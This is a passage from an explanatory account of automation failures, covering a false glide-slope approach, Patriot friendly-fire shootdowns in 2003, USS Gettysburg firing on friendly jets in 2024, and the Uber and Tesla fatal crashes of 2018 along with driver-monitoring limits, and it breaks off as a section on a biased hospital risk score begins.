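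On 20 December 2019, an Air France A318 approached Hyères, on the Mediterranean coast, with a tailwind that reached 50 knots. The airline had already told its pilots not to intercept the glide slope from above if they were above a 5-degree path, and the aircraft stayed below that limit at first. Then the autopilot levelled off at 1,900 feet, an altitude the crew had selected earlier and forgotten. As the aircraft flew level towards the runway, it crossed the 5-degree path and reached a 9-degree one. The nose rose to 30 degrees in about 20 seconds, and the pilots, busy with the landing checklist, did not notice until an automated voice called out "SPEED SPEED SPEED". The speed fell to 96 knots before they recovered. They had earlier declined the controller's offer of a holding pattern to lose height.

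Pilots therefore need to check a limit like this repeatedly during the approach. In 2020 Air France gave its pilots a quick way to do so. They double their height in thousands of feet to get the distance in miles at which a 5-degree path has that height. At 5,000 feet, for example, an aircraft closer than 10 miles is too high. Pilots who have not worked out their position must break off the approach. In *Acquisition of a false glide slope signal on approach* (2024), the BEA advises airlines to set a specific policy for joining the glide slope from above, to train pilots sufficiently, or both.

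In September 2025 a Boeing 767 freighter was making a practice automatic landing at Sydney when its autopilot lowered the nose and took it below the glide slope. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026), attributes the descent partly to a taxiing aircraft that disturbed the signal, which was a different cause from the one at Eindhoven. According to the report, Boeing told the bureau that a 767 software update planned for 2027 would improve the glide slope capture logic and make false captures less frequent.

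## Patriot air-defence batteries that fired on allied aircraft: Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each crew believed it was firing at an incoming missile. A Patriot crew that fires on a false lock has only seconds to stop the missile, whereas the pilots at Eindhoven could abandon their approach and fly another.

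A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either.

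How much the crew decides depends on the operating mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, explains the difference in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few other ways to influence the engagement. The designers took the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That instruction changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement.

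In 2003, Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### The Tornado on 23 March

At 02:48 local time, the second of a pair of Tornados was starting its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

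The missing signal was a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, so the Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry concluded that the fault was in the Tornado, most likely a power failure. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

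The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may not have made much difference, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

Other people had information that might have identified the Tornado. The aircraft was following the published speeds and heights for a return to the base, and an operations centre in Saudi Arabia was coordinating the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

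Waiting would probably also have helped. The Ministry of Defence summary says the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that expects a missile to hit within a minute has a strong reason not to wait.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

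On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings released by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and judged that it was itself the target. The reports made the operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

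Hawley reports that the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The Washington Post says instead that the centre ordered the launch. NBC News Clone's copy of a news report on the findings, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that this broke proper procedures. That wording fits Hawley's version better. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see two launches, and less than ten seconds later the missiles destroyed his aircraft.

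The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, operators mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile, but the summary doesn't explain how. Hawley says radar interference created a false missile track. The interceptor uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, and by his account it found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

False tracks of this kind did occur in Iraq. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, saw operators struggle with spurious ballistic missiles on their displays, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The Register (2004) quotes a description of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in and shouting "Don't shoot!" These accounts do not settle what happened near Karbala. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense,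 warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

If Hawley is right, a working transponder on the F/A-18 might not have saved it, because the crews were not trying to identify an aircraft. The Board did not say in its public summary whether White's IFF reply was missing. If the same interference reached both radars, the second battery's report added very little evidence.

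### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. With so few real targets, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a classifier recognises all nine missiles and mistakes a fraction f of friendly flights for missiles. The share of its alarms that are real is

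P = 9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |

A classifier that correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in about four out of five alarms. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, 96 percent of its alarms would have been correct. The Board noted that Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. Training crews to trust the system makes sense in such an attack, but it was dangerous in Iraq.

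The batteries fired in eleven engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were wrong. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The error rate per observation was lower still, because around 60 batteries could detect the same aircraft and the Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. These figures cover only the alarms that led to a launch, and the Board's summary does not count those that crews rejected. If the F/A-18's track came from interference, that error depended on how often interference produced false tracks as well as on the number of flights.

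*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives a higher share of friendly-fire incidents, three in twelve, because it includes a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it could let missiles through. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software let an Iraqi missile hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. In 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage.

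An independent second check is a better remedy. If it passed every real missile and rejected 99 percent of false alarms, the 41 false alarms in the table would fall to fewer than one. IFF and other units were supposed to provide this kind of check for Patriot crews. But the Tornado's IFF did not respond, and the batteries near Karbala may have been passing the same error to each other.

### The dispute over cause

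Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. It also concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the RAF's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The RAF Board listed the Tornado's IFF as just one of eight contributory factors.

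The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the transponder would have prevented the engagement. But some transponders were bound to fail across 41,000 flights, and a safe system has to allow for that. The Defense Science Board also criticised IFF as a whole. It said Mode 4 had performed very poorly and exercises had already revealed the problem, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found a lasting fix.

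The RAF Board also criticised the classification rules. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the rules were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The Board wanted much tighter rules, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Such rules might have missed a weapon Iraq had acquired unexpectedly, but that risk looks reasonable given the number of friendly aircraft in the air.

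The crews' training made the broad rules more dangerous. The inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper based on existing automation research. After the war, an Army investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq.

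The Defense Science Board put more weight on missing communication links than Central Command did. Patriot, surveillance aircraft and warships lacked the links and software to share and match their tracks, though commanders tended to assume they were doing so. Some batteries had only a weak connection to their own headquarters.

Ding traces these weaknesses to how the Army bought the software. Under contracts going back to 1985, Raytheon put off most operator feedback until the design was nearly complete, when it was too late to change much. Operators then had to compensate for the system's trouble telling friend from foe. This helps explain why known faults persisted for so long, but not why one battery went to war without its communications equipment or its Mode 1 codes.

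Hawley and Ding agree about the procurement process but disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems will eventually produce. Ding considers them predictable and largely preventable. Hawley's own 1992 paper supports Ding's view, because the failures it described were specific enough for the Army to act on.

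### Human approval in a minute or less

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts they can, because people are bad at watching a reliable system for long periods and need time to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control.

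The standby order of 2003 was meant to put a human decision back into the process. It failed because returning the launchers to ready, which was supposed only to prepare for that decision, let the system fire without a further command when it was in automatic mode. Requiring a separate command to fire would have removed the ambiguity, with a delay of a few seconds.

More time does not help much if the display is hard to read. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Ding recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to compare successive altitudes and calculate it themselves.

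The error may also have begun with data association. According to one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

### Changes after 2003

After the second loss, commanders barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force approved each engagement. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. Patriot was in effect out of the war, and luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

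The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that every kind of IFF failure trigger a cockpit warning. Either measure would alert the aircrew to an otherwise silent error so that they could act on it. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of tracks, and more control for operators.

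The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and began training crews to question the system's classifications, using cases like those from Iraq. According to Hawley, the most important change is the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But he reports that training did not get much longer and that crews moved on before they were fully proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

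### USS Gettysburg in December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's partly redacted investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

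As in the loss of the Tornado, the aircraft were friendly and on their way home, and the ship was not receiving the signals that should have identified them. This time the silent failure was on the ship. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. The investigators described a "false belief" that both systems were working properly. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

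The Gettysburg was less isolated than the Patriot battery in Kuwait, and people elsewhere in the carrier group had better information. A military lawyer on the group's staff noticed that what others had identified as a missile had a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, and TWZ reports that the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

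The decision to fire was also more clearly a human one. The published accounts describe nothing like the automatic launch near Karbala, and the investigators held the ship's captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available, and criticised the crew's reliance on the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. By contrast, Central Command announced no punishment for the loss of White's F/A-18, although Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director.

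An alarm on the Gettysburg was also probably more likely to be real than one in Iraq, because the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had launched a volley at the group that night. This may have made the alarm harder to doubt.

The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training and cohesion, and sailors who did not challenge the error forcefully enough. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. It also found the IFF problem on other ships and has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

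## Two cars that misread the road: Mountain View and Tempe, March 2018

Patriot crews saw an alarm before they had to act. In March 2018, two people in automated cars had only seconds to prevent a fatal crash, and neither got a useful warning. On 18 March in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Five days later in Mountain View, California, a Tesla steered into a highway barrier, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, investigated both crashes.

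The Tesla had Level 2 driver assistance, or partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver is responsible for watching the road. Uber was developing a system to do all the driving on routes it had mapped, and it paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency.

### Seven seconds on Highway 101

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March, Walter Huang was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control that follows the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, he was in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was about to split off towards another highway. A paved area called a gore separated the diverging lanes and ended at a concrete barrier.

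A lane-keeping system typically uses a camera to find the painted lines on either side of the car and steers between them. At a gore, one line continues beside the highway lane and another follows the exit. If the system mistakes the exit line for the left edge of its own lane, it will steer left into the gore to stay centred. Worn paint makes this mistake more likely. The NTSB attributes the steering to "system limitations", but following the wrong line would fit the car's movements. It would also fit an ABC7 News report that the car had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips, and that Huang had taken over to stay in his lane.

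Electrek (2018) reproduced the timeline from the NTSB's preliminary report. Eight seconds before the crash, the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. It began to steer left a second later, and by four seconds before the crash it was no longer following the other car. Over the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph, and neither Huang nor the car braked or steered away.

This kind of cruise control normally speeds up to the driver's chosen speed when it has no car to follow. But the car the Tesla had been following had presumably stayed in the lane, so its disappearance was evidence that the Tesla had left the lane. The extra speed raised the energy of the impact by about 30 percent.

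The car gave no collision warning. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*, the researcher Todd Humphreys called the car "silent" as it drove into the barrier, though he thought its radar must have detected the metal in front. Collision warning systems commonly ignored stationary objects at highway speed, even when radar detected them, because signs and bridges would otherwise set off constant alarms.

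After the crash, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to include roadside barriers in its tests of collision avoidance. NHTSA (2020) replied with a list of research on cross-traffic, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but mentioned no work on barriers.

Good Morning America (2018) reported that Tesla blamed the severity of the crash on the attenuator, a cushion in front of the concrete, which had been crushed in an earlier accident. The damage does not explain why the car left its lane, but the NTSB agreed that it made Huang's injuries worse. The agency criticised the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the state transport department for slow repairs.

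### Steering-wheel torque as a proxy for attention

Autopilot depended on an attentive driver, but the car did not measure attention directly. It measured torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, because a person holding the wheel usually turns it slightly. Torque was a proxy for hands on the wheel, which were a proxy for attention to the road.

A light grip on the steering wheel may produce too little torque to register, while a weight attached to the wheel can produce enough to be detected as a hand. A driver who is holding the wheel can also be distracted by a phone in the other hand.

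In the last minute before the crash, the car detected Huang's hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds. By that measure, he was engaged for more than half of the minute. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, and that the car's ineffective monitoring of its driver had contributed to the crash.

The car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel during the last six seconds before the crash. It had begun to steer left only a second before that, so he may still have been touching the wheel when the error started. A torque sensor could not show whether he had noticed the error.

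Tesla replied that the driver, Huang, had received hands-on warnings earlier in the drive and had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view before the barrier, according to Tesla Motors Club's *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Autopilot Crash* (2018). The clear view is a fair point, since Huang had corrected the same error before. The warnings are weaker evidence because they had nothing to do with the barrier. The car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert during the final stretch of Autopilot use, which lasted almost 19 minutes, according to the preliminary report quoted in EEJournal. All three came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

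### Changing labels in Tempe

The Uber test car was a modified Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no crosswalk.

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and kept tracking her until the car hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the successive labels and predicted paths the system assigned to her.

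| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
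| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a likely goal based on its label. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

When the label changed, the system kept following the right object but started a new track, without the positions it had recorded under the old label. It then had no movement from which to calculate a direction. If a label lasted long enough to build up a short history, the system's assumed goal still led it to predict that Herzberg would move along the lane, although she was walking across it.

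Classifying the person as a pedestrian once might not have been enough, because the software did not include crossing the road outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict such a crossing from measured movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalking and trained for it.

### The path in the discarded positions

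The discarded positions were enough for a rough prediction. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb when the system detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, which the lane widths in the NTSB report put about 20 feet from the curb. She had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 5.9 feet a second. If she kept going, her distance from the curb when the car arrived would be

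x = 20 + 5.9 × 3.9 ≈ 43 feet

The test car's lane lay about 33 to 47 feet from the curb. Almost four seconds before the car hit her, a straight line drawn through two of her positions therefore led into that lane.

The system could have stopped the car in that time. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, and limited how quickly it could build up. From 44.6 mph, a stop within both limits takes about 137 feet, so braking had to begin no later than roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. That leaves nearly two seconds to spare, although the calculation has the benefit of hindsight and real sensor readings are noisier than the two positions it uses.

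### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted a collision and could no longer steer clear. Avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software began what Uber called "action suppression", a delay in braking that lasted one second or until the operator took over. During the delay, the software checked whether the danger was real. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

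Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The concern was reasonable for an experimental system, as Patriot's false alarms suggest. But after the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

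The operator looked up about a second before the crash. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The one-second suppression of braking probably mattered less than the system's loss of the pedestrian's path. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its existing limits, a rough calculation puts the impact speed in the low thirties (mph), because the braking force would still have been building up. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how quickly that force could increase. The same calculation with the new limit gives a speed in the low twenties, which would have been much less dangerous.

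The Volvo's factory safety system might have done better still. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In the simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of the variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

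The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its result is probably too favourable. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model of Volvo, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had replaced an independent check with a system that was, in some respects, worse at emergency braking.

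### Uncertainty that never reached the operator

The system changed its label for the same object at least seven times in 4.4 seconds. Anyone watching those labels could have seen that the system was failing to identify it. But the tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement, and gave no alert about the labels.

The software didn't use the uncertainty to drive more cautiously either. At each moment it took the latest label and planned as if that label were right. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it switched among labels that implied different paths, but none of those paths crossed the car's lane, so it saw no reason to brake. (It did begin to slow slightly near the end, for a planned right turn.)

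The scores of the tracker that lost the sheep in the first section showed signs of its error. The Tempe system showed a clearer sign seconds before the crash, when it kept changing the object's label. A runtime monitor could have counted these changes and slowed the car when they passed some limit, without having to identify the object as a bicycle or a pedestrian.

Such a monitor would also have raised false alarms. If labels flickered this much on ordinary trips, operators would soon have learned to ignore a chime at every change. Slowing down would be a better response, because it gains time without the operator having to interpret anything. The monitor's limit would have to come from data on normal driving, and Uber had plenty, because its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

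### The driver and the operator

Huang's car did not report its error, so the only working check was his own view of the road, and he was probably looking at his phone. The preliminary timeline shows no sign of uncertainty like the changing labels in Tempe, so alerting him when the system was uncertain might not have helped. He needed a check from another source, such as a map that showed the gore or a warning that the car was heading for a fixed object.

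The Tempe operator was supervising a system that nearly always drove correctly. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had no disciplinary record. On the night of the crash, while the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of road where the crash later happened.

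The operator told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view.

Her distraction was misuse, but Uber had also given her the kind of long monitoring job that Hawley doubted Patriot crews could sustain. The NTSB called her distraction typical of automation complacency, the inattention that such work tends to produce. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put a second person in each car to record events. It then gave both jobs to one operator, partly because the new tablet made recording easier. This allowed Uber to run more cars, but it removed a colleague who could have watched the road and might have objected to the phone.

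The company had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they used the recordings to catch 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash.

### Findings and replies

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's distraction. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

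The probable cause for Mountain View lists Autopilot steering into the gore first, then Huang's distraction and overreliance. The emphasis may differ from Tempe because the Tempe system was experimental. The NTSB expected such a system to make mistakes, so it concentrated on the people and safeguards meant to catch them. Even so, putting the Tempe operator first draws attention away from a design that relied on her to act but warned her 0.2 seconds before impact.

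Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed, and to account for the possibility of pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. Volvo's safety system stayed on, and each car carried two people. A camera monitored the person in the driver's seat, and if they looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded and a report went to a supervisor.

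According to Uber's simulation, the new software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber wrote the fixes after studying this crash, so the same scenario is a fairly easy test. Uber said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that it valued the "thoroughness" of the investigation.

The response to the Mountain View crash was more contentious. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, criticised a "lack of system safeguards" against foreseeable misuse, and investigators accused federal regulators of a lack of leadership, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). NHTSA replied that it had not found grounds for a defect investigation of Autopilot. It also rejected a proposal to verify that manufacturers restrict partial automation to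 the conditions they designed it for. It said systems and road conditions vary so much that a suitable standard would be extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to develop.

NHTSA repeatedly stated in its letter that drivers must remain fully engaged. That is the driver's duty, but stating it does not solve the problem the NTSB had identified, which was that the car could not detect whether the driver was engaged. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to improve how they check driver attention during Autopilot use.

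### From steering wheels to cameras

Many newer cars use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. Gaze is a better proxy for attention than steering-wheel torque, but it is still imperfect. Two crashes in early 2024 show how it can fail. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what the cameras recorded.

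In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stationary car at almost 75 mph and killed that car's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the car's centre screen. The system normally gave an alert after a driver looked away for five seconds, but each glance at the road restarted the countdown, so it treated him as attentive.

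The car had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he had gone back to the screen. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. For its top safety rating, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) requires a system to detect when a driver has looked away for 10 seconds within any 30, and to reset the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Under those rules, his behaviour would have counted as distraction, though it is less certain that another alert would have changed it.

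In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing their drivers. The camera recorded the Ford's driver looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds. One image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver in the same position look directly at a phone, the system consistently classified his gaze as on the windshield.

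The camera measured the direction of her eyes fairly well, but it could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The driver was also impaired, which a forward gaze may not reveal. Ford pointed to the impairment in its response and said it would give the NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration", David Shepardson of Reuters reported.

The Ford system was still better than measuring torque alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all new cars with partial automation to add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish the road from objects held in front of it, and issue alerts sooner. It made the same recommendations to Ford.

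### US rules and investigations in 2025 and 2026

The NTSB had first asked for US performance standards for driver monitoring after the Mountain View crash. NHTSA presented initial results from its research in November 2025 but had not issued a standard by March 2026. The NTSB had also asked SAE International, an engineering society, to help, but it never replied. Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and it extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026.

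Poor crash records make it harder to judge how well partial automation works. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the reports up to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. This does not show that Teslas crash more often than other cars with similar features, because Tesla's cars send the company data that reveal many of their crashes, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes from a message board and from an NTSB inquiry. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to propose rules on recording data about partial automation.

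NHTSA now investigates Tesla more actively than it did in 2020. In October 2025, it opened a probe of 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). These cars had Full Self-Driving, which is more capable than Autopilot but still requires the driver's attention.

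In March 2026 the agency escalated a separate probe of 3.2 million cars, over concern that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. The suspected failure is silent, like the one in Mountain View, because a driver who relies on the car may not know that its cameras no longer have a clear view.

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special investigation, adding to a total of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

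NBC News found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about the videos. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats.

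## A hospital algorithm that looked for cost when it was meant to find need

US health systems bought a risk score to find patients who needed extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and the health systems treated the patients with the highest predicted costs as the ones with the greatest needs. Sicker patients usually do cost more, which made cost a much stronger proxy for need than steering-wheel torque was for a driver's attention. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the score ranked Black patients too low.

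### Choosing patients for extra care

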